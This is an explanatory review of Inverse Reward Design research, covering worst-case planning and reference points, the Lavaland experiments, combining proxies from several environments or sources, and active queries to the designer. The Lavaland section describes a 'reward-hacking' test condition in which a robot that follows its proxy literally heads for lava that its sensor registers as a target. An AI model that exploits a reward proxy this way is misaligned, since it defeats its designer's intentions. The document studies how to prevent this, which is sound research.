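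In both versions, an engineer who increases the sample size to make the inference more accurate also makes the robot more cautious. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that the worst of a set of samples falls around some low percentile of the posterior, which relates the rule to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure of how bad an outcome to prepare for. The worst of nine samples falls at the 10th percentile on average, and the worst of 99 at the 1st. Suppose the robot thought there was a 1 per cent chance that lava was harmful. With ten samples, it would probably draw no reward function that penalizes lava and would drive straight across, but with a thousand it would almost certainly draw one and go round.

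The worst-case rule does not always avoid lava, either. Route C scores −13 at worst, so the cautious robot would cross the lava if the only dirt path took twenty steps. With a harmful lava weight of −1,000, it would accept a detour of about a thousand steps. The range of the prior therefore determines how long a detour the robot will take to avoid something unfamiliar, and Alice's proxy provides no evidence about that range. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension of the method, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. A robot that did only this would take a dirt path of any length rather than a single step on lava, because dirt steps score −1 under every candidate.

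### Why worst cases need a reference point

Worst-case planning has a flaw that averaging does not. Take a reward with a single feature, whose weight is either +1 or −1, and two actions with feature values of 3 and 2. Then subtract the same amount from both values, as if an engineer had moved the zero on a measuring scale:

| Amount subtracted | Feature values | Worst case for the first action | Worst case for the second action | Choice |
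|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | −3 | −2 | second |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | second |
| 3 | 0 and −1 | 0 | −1 | first |

The choice changes from row to row, even though the actions, the difference between them and the candidate weights stay the same. A robot that averaged over the candidate weights would make the same choice in every row. If the weight of +1 had a probability of 60 per cent, for example, the average weight would be 0.2 and the first action would always be 0.2 ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a worst-case planner will always choose an action whose features happen to be zero, unless the alternative is better under every candidate. This is clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary.

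It can also send the cautious robot back into the lava. Suppose a faulty counter reads one lava step too few on every route, so that it reads zero for route C and minus one for route D. Route C now scores −3 whatever the lava weight is. Route D scores −7 + 10 = 3 if lava is harmful and −7 − 10 = −17 if it is good. The worst case is now −17 for the dirt path and −3 for the lava route, so the robot takes route C. Such shifts don't change the posterior, because its normalizing constant cancels them, but the planning rule has no such constant.

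Hadfield-Menell ran into a form of this problem. He told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely, and that it took him a long time to see why. The posterior leaves the overall level of each candidate reward undetermined, so each sampled reward has its own arbitrary constant, which is added to the score of every route. Suppose the constant is 0 in the sample where lava is harmful and −30 in the one where lava is good. Under the second sample, route C scores 7 − 30 = −23 and route D scores −7 − 30 = −37. These are now the worst cases for both routes, so the −30 alone makes the robot choose route C, which crosses the lava.

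Filan wondered why the constants would not cancel. They do for averages, since every route receives the same average constant, and Hadfield-Menell granted that Filan might be right about that case. The thesis's stronger claim, that perfect inference would remove the problem, seems wrong for worst cases. In the two-action example, the robot does no sampling and knows exactly which weights are possible, but its choice still depends on where the zero is.

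The remedy is to compare each route with something fixed, under the same candidate reward. The robot subtracts from each candidate's score an adjustment cᵢ of its own:

choose ξ to maximize minᵢ [wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ]

If cᵢ is the score of some reference behaviour under candidate i, then that behaviour, the reference point, scores zero under every candidate after the adjustment. An arbitrary constant in a candidate reward changes the scores of the route and the reference point equally, so it cancels out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of reference point.

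One option is to use the robot's starting state as the reference point, so that every candidate reward gives that state a value of zero. A robot that is very unsure about everything around it will then stay where it is, or try to. A drawback is that the robot treats whatever it starts on as neutral. If somebody set it down on lava, lava would score zero under every candidate, while dirt would score 10 better or 10 worse, so a cautious robot would have a reason to stay on the lava.

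Another choice is the robot's behaviour in training, summarised by the feature expectations φ̃. The adjustment becomes cᵢ = wᵢᵀφ̃, and the robot looks for a route that compares well with its training behaviour under every candidate. In Alice's training environment the robot took route A, six steps on dirt. Route D is one step longer, so it scores −1 relative to route A whatever lava is worth. Route C is three steps shorter but crosses lava, so it scores 3 − 10 = −7 at worst, and the robot takes route D. The faulty counter does no harm as long as it was equally faulty in training. When uncertain, this robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it met under Alice's proxy.

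The remaining choice compares a trajectory with all the others:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

After this adjustment, a trajectory's score is the logarithm of the probability that a maximum-entropy agent with reward wᵢ would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely describe this as controlling for the total reward available. The robot picks a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate reward.

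If the alternatives are the two routes now in front of Alice's robot, this adjustment leads it into the lava. Route C, through the lava, is 6 worse than route D, the dirt path, if lava is harmful, and 14 better if lava is good. The robot counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so the adjusted worst case is about −6 for the lava route and about −14 for the dirt path. The posterior and the worst-case rule are the same as before, so the reference point alone determines whether the robot crosses the lava.

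### What the robot does when it is unsure

Hadfield-Menell raised this technical difficulty when Filan asked whether a robot that interprets its instructions can be predictable, and it answers the question better than his remarks about Emacs. A robot that is to behave differently when it doesn't know what to do can't work out that behavior from the posterior, since the posterior is what left it unsure. The designer therefore has to specify a fallback by choosing the reference point. Hadfield-Menell described this as the place in the mathematics where one puts in the predictable part of what the system will do. In effect, the robot checks whether the trade-offs in its new surroundings resemble those it met in training, and if they don't, it falls back on something the designer chose.

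This answers part of the objection. If the starting state is the reference point, we can predict that a badly confused robot will try to stay put, whereas we can't predict what a robot that takes its reward literally will do in unfamiliar terrain. It is harder to predict when the robot will be confused enough to stay put, because that depends on the posterior, the sample size and the other routes available. A robot may be as unsure about a new kind of gravel as it is about lava. Even when stopping is predictable, it can be dangerous, for example on a level crossing.

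### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid on which a robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. Each cell is dirt, grass, target or lava. The true reward is higher when the robot reaches the target quickly, stays off the grass and avoids lava. They generated the maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells match. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, so the ratio of dirt to grass is unchanged but the robot meets lava for the first time.

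The name "lava" may be slightly misleading. Filan remarked that a robot that doesn't know lava will destroy it lacks knowledge of how the world works, whereas IRD deals with ignorance of what people want. He suggested imagining lava that the robot can cross safely but that makes it hot enough to burn anyone who touches it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell accepted the correction. He also contrasted IRD with methods that discourage a robot from doing things it cannot undo, which would keep it out of lava that traps it but not out of lava that is bad only because of a preference the designer forgot to mention.

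The experiment had four conditions. Two of them are proofs of concept, in which the robot's sensors report terrain directly.

In the *side-effect* condition, the robot has one indicator for each of the four terrain types, including lava. As in the route example, lava does not appear in training.

The *reward-hacking* condition gives the robot two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target, for six features in all. The sensors always agree in training. In the test, lava registers as a target on the first sensor and as grass on the second, and the proxy uses only the first. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. IRD considers a reward based on the second sensor just as probable as the proxy, because it would have produced the same behaviour in training. If a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava is worth +1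 by the first sensor and −0.2 by the second, while the real target is worth +1 by both. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes to the real target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that these conditions are unrealistic. A designer who forgot about lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector. In the other two conditions, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain indicators. The numbers are drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) specific to the cell's terrain type, so two grass cells have similar but not identical numbers. Lava has its own distribution, but the robot has not been told that this terrain type exists.

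In the *raw-observation* condition, the proxy is a linear formula that turns the 50 numbers directly into a reward. The experimenters fitted it to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target to give values close to +0.1, −0.2 and +1. In the *classifier* condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and gave the labels the same three values. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels a lava cell as one of those three.

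The robot can be uncertain about lava, and avoid it, without recognizing it as a separate kind of terrain. Suppose one of the 50 numbers were surface temperature, and all the training terrain were cool. Even a large change to the weight on temperature would not affect the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior would include candidates that reward heat and others that penalize it. The robot would avoid the lava cells because these candidates give similar rewards for dirt and grass but very different rewards for anything hot.

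### Results

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six planners, one for each combination of the two versions of the worst-case rule and the three reference points. They tested the planners with the side-effect and reward-hacking features. The version of the rule made the largest difference, and taking the worst case at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They attributed this to the approximate inference. A single sampled reward has to capture the worst case for only one type of terrain at each step, but for all types at once over a whole trajectory.

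The choice of reference point also mattered a good deal, and the training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, since with only 5 per cent lava the robot can usually find a route much like those it took in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. That seems right, because a robot sent somewhere with no dirt paths could not reproduce its training behaviour, and trying to come close might be a poor guide to what Alice would want there.

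The main experiment compared robots that used IRD with a robot that followed the proxy literally. The IRD robots used either sampled proxies or the demonstration method to estimate the normalizing constant. The measure was the proportion of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

In both proofs of concept, the IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say these robots reliably avoided side effects and reward hacking in these simple problems, and they stress that the same inference handled both. They report the rates only in bar charts, on a scale that stops at 40 per cent for the proofs of concept and 80 per cent for the other two conditions. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked what the error bars stood for, and the published caption does not explain them. The charts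 show the direction of the result clearly enough, but its size is hard to judge.

With raw observations, the results were about the same as in the proofs of concept. This is the most impressive of the four findings because the robot avoided a danger that neither its designer nor its sensors had a category for.

All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because it labels each cell before scoring it, so a single lava cell mislabelled as a target can attract it from some distance. If a map had ten lava cells and the classifier independently mislabelled each as a target with 10 per cent probability, the chance of at least one false target would be 65 per cent.

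The IRD robots did worse for another reason. They look for a linear reward over the 50 raw numbers, but the proxy's behaviour in training depends on labels that a classifier computes from those numbers, and no linear formula reproduces the classifier exactly. The robots have to find a linear reward that roughly matches the behaviour and work out which parts of that reward are uncertain. With raw observations, the proxy is itself a linear formula over the same numbers, so the matching is much easier.

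This weakness matters because the classifier condition is closest to Alice's story, and many engineers would, like her, write a reward in terms of a classifier's labels. The method handled an unforeseen terrain well when the proxy had the same mathematical form as the rewards in the prior, but much less well when it had a different form.

The measure also favours caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose it, reasoning that a conservative robot should avoid a type of cell nobody has seen. But a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The lava rate does not show how often the robots reached the target, how long their detours were, or how much true reward they collected. The preliminary comparison may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because it was used to select the planner and had the same features as two of the four main conditions.

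It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the inference, because the IRD robots differed from the literal robot both in having a posterior and in planning for the worst case. Testing a robot that planned with the posterior's average would have helped separate the two, and so would testing one that avoided any cell unlike those in training. The second comparison seems particularly important because, in Lavaland, avoiding whatever is new produces nearly the same behavior as avoiding whatever the reward leaves uncertain. In principle, the two are different. If Alice's robot met a new kind of flower beside a dirt path, and the posterior made it confident that flowers did not matter, IRD would let it drive past, while a novelty detector would turn it back.

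Most importantly, no human designer took part. The experimenters drew the proxies at random in the proofs of concept and computed them from the three chosen values in the other conditions. The tests therefore show what a robot can do with a proxy that omits lava, but not whether real people choose proxies in the way the likelihood assumes. A NeurIPS reviewer called the environments simple toy problems, suitable for illustration, and asked for a real-world task with a reward obtained from a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed studies with people as future work. The thesis includes some, but the robots in those studies planned with the posterior's average, so the studies did not test worst-case planning with a proxy written by a person.

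The experiments had other limits. Every reward was linear. The unforeseen terrain was also always bad, so the only downside of avoiding it was a few extra steps.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a risk-averse robot avoids good things the designer did not foresee, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad things such as lava. The robot has the same evidence about both until it knows which one it has found.

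The route example shows what this can cost. If the unfamiliar cell on route C is really worth −10, the cautious robot gains 6 by taking the dirt path. If it is worth +10, the robot loses 14. With the two equally likely, as in Alice's posterior, the dirt path is 4 worse on average. Let p be the probability that the cell is harmful. Route C then has an average score of

−3 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 7 − 20p

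which falls below the −7 of the dirt path only when p is greater than 0.7. Caution therefore pays on average if more than 70 per cent of such surprises are bad, or if the bad ones are a good deal worse than the good ones are good. That is plausible for a household robot, since most of the untried things it could do in a living room would make the room worse. It is much less plausible where the purpose of the work is to find something new.

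Changing the reference point does not solve this. If the robot compares each route with the alternatives, it counts missed opportunities, but in Alice's case it also crosses the cell whether the cell is lava or gold. The robot needs more evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be most important for deciding what to ask the designer next. If Alice told the robot what a step on lava was worth to her, it would know whether route C scores −13 or +7.

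## Combining rewards designed for different situations

Alice could give the robot more evidence by writing more rewards. The inference described so far starts from one proxy and a single fixed training environment, as does the version by Mindermann and colleagues. Most engineers have to design for several environments. According to Ratner and colleagues, a designer typically looks for one reward that works in all of them at once, which they call *joint* reward design. When she changes a weight to correct the robot's behaviour in one environment and this spoils its behaviour in another, she has to tune the reward again. In their alternative, *independent* reward design, she writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the inference derives a common reward from them.

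### One proxy for each environment

If w̃ᵢ is the proxy for environment M̃ᵢ, and there are N environments, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Each factor after the prior is the earlier single-proxy likelihood, with its own normalizing constant. Multiplying them is valid only if the proxies are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the true reward, what Alice writes for one environment doesn't influence what she writes for another. Ratner and colleagues call this a reasonable simplification. The assumption would fail if Alice started each environment with her weights from the last one, because a mistake could carry over and the robot would count it several times.

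A small example shows what the product adds. Alice's yard has the same two routes as before. Route A takes six steps on dirt, and route B takes four steps, two of them on grass. Alice also writes a reward for a park, where route E takes four steps, two of them on grass, and route F goes round the lawn in twelve steps on dirt. The step reward and β are unchanged, but Alice can now set the extra weight on grass to 0, −2 or −8. The robot starts by treating the same three values as equally likely to be her true weight. She writes −2 for the yard, where the robot takes route A, and 0 for the park, where it takes route E.

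| True grass weight | Posterior from the yard alone | Posterior from the park alone | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| −8 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weights of −2 and −8 both keep the robot off the grass in the yard, so Alice's choice there fits either one. Her choice in the park fits either −2 or 0, because both send the robot across the lawn. Only −2 makes both choices sensible, so its probability rises to 81 per cent.

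Her two proxies give contradictory values. Averaging them would not help, because the two routes in the yard tie at the average, −1. The inference works because it compares the behaviour that the proxies produce and ignores their values.

The example also shows why it is easier to design a separate reward for each environment. In the yard, any grass weight below −1 gives the right route, and in the park, any weight above −4 does. A designer writing one reward for both has to find a weight between −4 and −1. This is not hard with one weight, but with five or ten weights and as many environments, the region of weights that work in all of them can be very small.

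Rewards designed for different environments can also show how the designer values different features, such as grass in a yard and lava in a quarry, but someone still has to think of including an environment with lava.

Theoretical results on how much extra environments can help inverse reinforcement learning carry over fairly directly to IRD. Observing an agent in one fixed environment is known not to be enough to identify its reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that if the learner can choose how actions lead to new states, a small number of such experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the behaviour of experts acting in different environments determines the reward up to a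 constant in certain cases. It also proves that when the environment contains variables the agent cannot influence, the reward may remain unidentifiable however many experts are observed.

Ratner and colleagues sample from this product with the Metropolis algorithm. With 100 sampled proxies and five environments, estimating the normalizing constants takes 500 planning runs. The robot then plans with the posterior mean. In the example, the mean grass weight is about −1.6, so the robot goes around the grass in the yard and crosses it in the park. Averaging over candidates gives a robot no particular reason to avoid lava, but Ratner and colleagues were trying to make rewards easier to write.

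### Do people write better rewards this way?

Unlike the Lavaland experiments, these involved human participants. Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to use sliders to set the weights of a reward for a robot crossing a grid. Every participant worked with the same five training environments, once setting weights for each environment separately and once for all five together. No two environments had the same mix of terrain, and none contained every type. The researchers judged the resulting rewards by their *regret*, the true reward lost by planning with the resulting reward instead of the true one, on 100 other randomly generated environments.

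Independent design led to lower regret and took less time. Its mean rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design.

The other study used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Sixty participants set four weights, for the distance of the robot's hand from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Independent design did better here too. Across both studies, it took 51.4 per cent less time on average, with 69.8 per cent less regret and an 84.6 per cent higher rating for ease of use. The ease-of-use rating more than doubled in the grid world, so it must have risen considerably less with the arm.

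So far, independent design has differed from joint design in two ways: participants wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the robot applied IRD to those rewards. Ratner and colleagues therefore added a baseline that applies IRD to the jointly designed reward, as if the designer had written the same proxy in every environment. This lowered the regret of joint design in the grid world, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies.

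Under this baseline's formula, a joint reward that produces the right behaviour in all five environments leads to the same posterior as five separate rewards that each do so in their own environment. Sampling error aside, the remaining difference must come from the participants, who got the behaviour right less often when a single reward had to work in every environment. So independent design helps people produce good rewards, rather than extracting more information from a good reward.

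A good joint reward might even be stronger evidence of what the designer wants than separate rewards. Suppose Alice had chosen −2 as a single weight for the yard and the park after comparing how each of the three weights performed across both places. The exact calculation would give −2 a probability of 88 per cent instead of 81, because she would have rejected each alternative for its total performance. The advantage of separate design therefore depends on how much more reliably people can design rewards for one situation at a time.

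### Where the advantage comes from

Three follow-up studies in the grid world, each with 80 participants, tested when independent design helps. On average across these studies, independent design took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. These improvements are clear but much smaller than in the main studies.

One study varied how many rewards would produce the desired path in each environment, and how many would do so in all the environments at once. Participants spent less time on an environment when more rewards worked there. But those easy environments were less informative, because a designer who found one of many workable rewards could still be far from the true one. Independent design clearly reduced regret when many rewards worked in each environment, but the improvement was not statistically significant when few did, since each separate task was then nearly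 as hard as the joint one.

Another study varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each environment. Independent design was better with three or four types, and about equal with two or all five. With two types, there is only one trade-off to get right, which is easy with either method. With all five, the designer has to set every weight in every environment, so dividing the work doesn't reduce it. The last study compared sets of three, five, seven and nine environments. Independent design led to lower regret and was easier to use at every set size, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five environments.

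The original study's grid world had five environments, each with only some of the terrain types. These turned out to be roughly the conditions that suit the method best, which probably explains part of the gap between the two sets of figures. Ratner and colleagues also word their claim differently in the two versions of the abstract. They write in the preprint that independent design outperforms joint design, but in the published version that it "compares favorably".

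In the original grid-world study, every participant did the independent condition first. Ratner and colleagues think this order slightly disadvantaged their method, because practice should have helped participants with the joint condition, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect. After a pilot of the robot arm study showed strong learning effects, they varied the order, and the result still held.

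A more serious limitation is that the participants never had to decide what they wanted. The experimenters chose a true reward, showed participants the best path under it, and asked them to write a reward that would reproduce that path. This made regret measurable, but it ruled out the mistakes designers make when deciding what they want. For example, participants were unlikely to forget about lava when the correct path was on the screen. The studies are good evidence that people tune weights better in small pieces, but weak evidence about how well a written reward reflects its designer's intention.

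Ratner and colleagues also leave open the question of which environments to pick when there are thousands. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system proposes the next environment, and the method accepts both separate and joint rewards.

### When the sources disagree

The product of likelihoods can also include evidence other than proxies. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal a reward, including demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, switching the robot off and writing a proxy. Each signal gets its own rationality parameter, and if the signals are conditionally independent, their likelihoods multiply as before. The paper warns, however, that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

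Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof take up that case in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021). In their example, a person says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says will assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while a method that learns from her choices will assign a high probability to her preferring cake. Perhaps she talks about toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and gives in to temptation. At least one of the methods has a bad model of her, but the data don't show which.

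To illustrate the effect of multiplication with invented numbers, suppose there is a third possibility, that she would really like pasta. Both methods give it a low probability.

| What she wants | Probability of what she said | Probability of what she ate | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |

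The robot concludes that she probably wants pasta. Every product in the table is tiny, which should warn us that something is wrong with the models, but rescaling hides how small the products are, as it did when the robot's prior left out Alice's true weight on grass. The result is also fragile, because the more overconfident model determines it, whether or not that model is better. If the model of her eating were more confident and put 0.0001 where it now has 0.001, cake would be ten times as probable as toast.

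One could improve the models by including human biases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this helps, but they also think nobody will get such a model exactly right, so they look for a method that tolerates the error.

Multiplying likelihoods does not always work this badly. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) multiplied likelihoods for four kinds of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. They then corrupted one kind at a time without adjusting the model. In the two grid worlds they highlight, the combined method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the faulty source was comparisons, ratings or stops, while methods that relied on the faulty source alone fell to as little as 10 per cent. Faulty demonstrations cut the combined method to between 38 and 50 per cent, about the same damage as corrupting all four sources.

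These corruptions were mostly extra noise or wrong settings for the feedback's noise level. Three reliable sources can outweigh a noisy one. The toast-and-cake case is harder because its only two sources give strong but opposite evidence.

### What a combined distribution should look like

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to retreat to a broader distribution over rewards that reflects both sources, rather than try to find out which one is right. How broad it should be depends on how the robot will use it. They assume that the robot can learn more about the reward while it works, since a household robot shouldn't have to find out how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. Such a robot has to earn some reward now, learn about the true reward, and avoid closing off options that may turn out to matter. From these requirements, they derive four desiderata for combining two input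 rewards that are linear in the same features.

The distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one input reward or the other. This covers the case where each input has a few wrong weights, independently of the other, and the true reward combines correct weights from both.

The combined set of possible rewards should also include intermediate trade-offs. In their example, an assistant is booking one of four flights, which cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The traveller said she wanted the shortest flight, but in the past she usually took cheap ones. Her request gives a reward with weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which favours the $9 flight. Her past choices give weights of −9 and −1, which favour the $1 flight. With weights of −5 and −5 the $2 flight would be best, and with −4 and −6 the $6 flight would be. The assistant should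 keep all four flights open until it has asked her.

The distribution should also be *informative*, meaning that where the input rewards agree on behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should agree on it too. If both inputs lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot should not have to ask whether to use soap. The strong form of this requirement applies when the inputs agree on even a single feature of the behaviour. The medium form applies only when they produce the same behaviour overall, and the weak form only when every reward that takes each of its weights from one input or the other also produces that behaviour.

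Finally, the distribution should be *balanced*, meaning that rewards drawn from it lead to each input reward's behaviour about equally often. Otherwise a robot that tries to keep its options open will give too little weight to one of the inputs.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) assumes that each of the two input rewards produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, though possibly for different tasks. It mixes the behaviours that the rewards produce instead of mixing the rewards' weights.

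To produce one sample, the computer draws a random number b between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of trajectories, each from an agent that follows the first input reward with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it, and that reward becomes the sample. Repeating this with new values of b builds up the distribution.

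Mixing behaviours matters because averaging the rewards' weights can produce behaviour that neither reward would produce alone. For example, one reward might count portions of cake and another portions of toast. A robot can make one portion of either and leave the kitchen clean, or make four-fifths of a portion of each and leave it filthy. Either reward alone would lead to a clean kitchen. Their average gives 0.5 to each clean option and 0.8 to the filthy one, so a robot following it would leave the kitchen filthy.

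MIRD avoids this, because the inverse reinforcement learning it uses finds a reward whose feature expectations match those of the trajectories. If the two inputs have feature expectations φ̃₁ and φ̃₂, every reward w in the distribution therefore has

φ̃(w) = αφ̃₁ + (1 − α)φ̃₂

for some α between 0 and 1. If both inputs leave the kitchen clean, so does every sampled reward, which is the strong form of informativeness.

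Krasheninnikov and colleagues also derive a guarantee from this equation. Under the true weights w∗, the behaviour of any sampled reward is worth

αw∗ᵀφ̃₁ + (1 − α)w∗ᵀφ̃₂

In expectation, the robot never does worse than it would by following the worse of the two inputs, because an average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. This holds when the robot plans in the same slightly random way that the inference assumes. The guarantee is modest and offers no protection if both inputs are bad.

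The price is that MIRD leaves out most patchwork rewards. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents that follow any patchwork of the two inputs. Ten disputed weights already give 1,024 patchworks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods:

| Method | Informative about agreed behaviour | Includes all patchworks | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
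|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | medium | no | no | no |
| Bell curve around their average | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weighted averages of the two | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Weighted averages of all patchworks | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| One patchwork at random | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

No method in the table combines strong informativeness with all the patchworks, and none could, because the two requirements can demand opposite things.

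### Cake, toast or pasta

A toy kitchen illustrates the clash. The robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. It can't undo any of these steps. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a planning method that discourages actions that would reduce how well the robot could still do under other rewards in the distribution. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

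In one test, one input reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If both 3s are mistakes, pasta is the right dish, so a robot that takes this possibility seriously should avoid making the flour into dough. The methods that include all patchworks did avoid it. MIRD made dough, because both input rewards lead to cake or toast and neither leads to pasta. MIRD therefore failed by the first desideratum, but by strong informativeness it behaved correctly and MIRD-IF failed. Which verdict is right depends on how far one trusts two sources when they agree, which the experiment can't determine.

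A method can also be too cautious. In another test, both inputs favoured cake. The experimenters wrote one that way, and a learning method produced the other by inferring from a cake already in the kitchen that somebody wanted cake. The robot made another cake under every method except the bell curve. The bell curve for the value of cake had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that the value is negative, so the robot did not bake.

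The last test gave toast a reward of 1 and cake a smaller reward, between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot should make dough, which can be used for both, and then stop. The two versions of MIRD were the least likely to make toast just because its reward was larger. But they sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step occasionally gave dough a negative reward. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF on this test. Of the four possible combinations of the toast and cake weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither, so MIRD-IF starts with a slight bias towards toast.

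Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot must act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward. That seems a fair reading of a small experiment. They did not test how well either version supports learning from further questions, although two of their desiderata partly concern this. Each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which they expect to take too much computation in realistic environments.

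Neither version would help Alice's robot much at the edge of the lava. If both of her proxies give lava a weight of 0, every patchwork does too. The simulated trajectories contain no lava, so an inference that picks the single best reward for them, with a prior centred on zero, will set the lava weight to 0 in every sample. The original method would have left that weight very uncertain. MIRD broadens the distribution where two sources differ, but here both proxies give lava the same weight.

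## Asking the designer for more information

Alice wrote both of her proxies without thinking about lava, and a third written the same way would be no more help. The robot would do better to ask her for more information. Researchers have extended IRD to allow this. Mindermann and colleagues choose which rewards to show the designer, and He and Dragan choose which environments to show.

### What the best reward conceals

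In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice writes a reward for an agent that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalizes only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and the agent switches to a $7 nonstop flight, the best on the list. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights. The next time the agent shops, it buys a cheap overnight flight when she would have paid more to fly during the day.

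Applying IRD to Alice's reward doesn't reveal what she forgot. The agent learns that she likes the $7 flight best, but not how she would rank the flights she turned down. A person who knew only that she dislikes layovers likewise couldn't tell whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight or an expensive daytime one.

The agent can solve this by making Alice choose between flights she doesn't want. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the daytime flight, so the agent can infer that she minds flying overnight.

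Comparisons like this can reveal much more than Alice's favourite alone. Five rewards have five possible favourites but 120 possible rankings, and if she never made mistakes, comparing the rewards two at a time could reveal her full ranking.

### Choosing what to ask

Active Inverse Reward Design, by Mindermann and colleagues, turns reward design into a series of these choices. The system starts with a large set of candidate true rewards, all equally probable, and a smaller pool of proxies that it can show the designer. It plans once with each proxy in the training environment and stores the resulting behaviour. It then selects a few proxies, together called a *query*. The designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour, and the system updates its probabilities with the IRD formula and selects another query.

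The system selects the query with the highest *expected information gain*:

I(Q) = H(w̃ | Q) − E[H(w̃ | Q, w)]

Here Q is the query, w̃ is the designer's answer, and w is a candidate true reward drawn from the current posterior. H now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain, on average, if the system already knew what she wanted.

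Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Alice would pay nothing or $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose also that the two flights differ only in price and time of day, and that β = 1.

| What Alice would pay to avoid flying overnight | Score of the $6 overnight flight | Score of the $8 daytime flight | Probability that she picks the daytime flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −6 | −8 | 0.12 |
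| $3 | −9 | −8 | 0.73 |

Overall, the agent expects Alice to pick the daytime flight with a probability of 43 per cent, so its uncertainty about her answer is 0.98 bits. If it knew her true reward, its uncertainty would still be 0.53 bits in the first case and 0.84 in the second, or 0.68 on average. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.30 bits. It would be one bit if Alice never made mistakes, because her answer would then reveal her true reward. If she picks the daytime flight, the probability that she minds flying overnight rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

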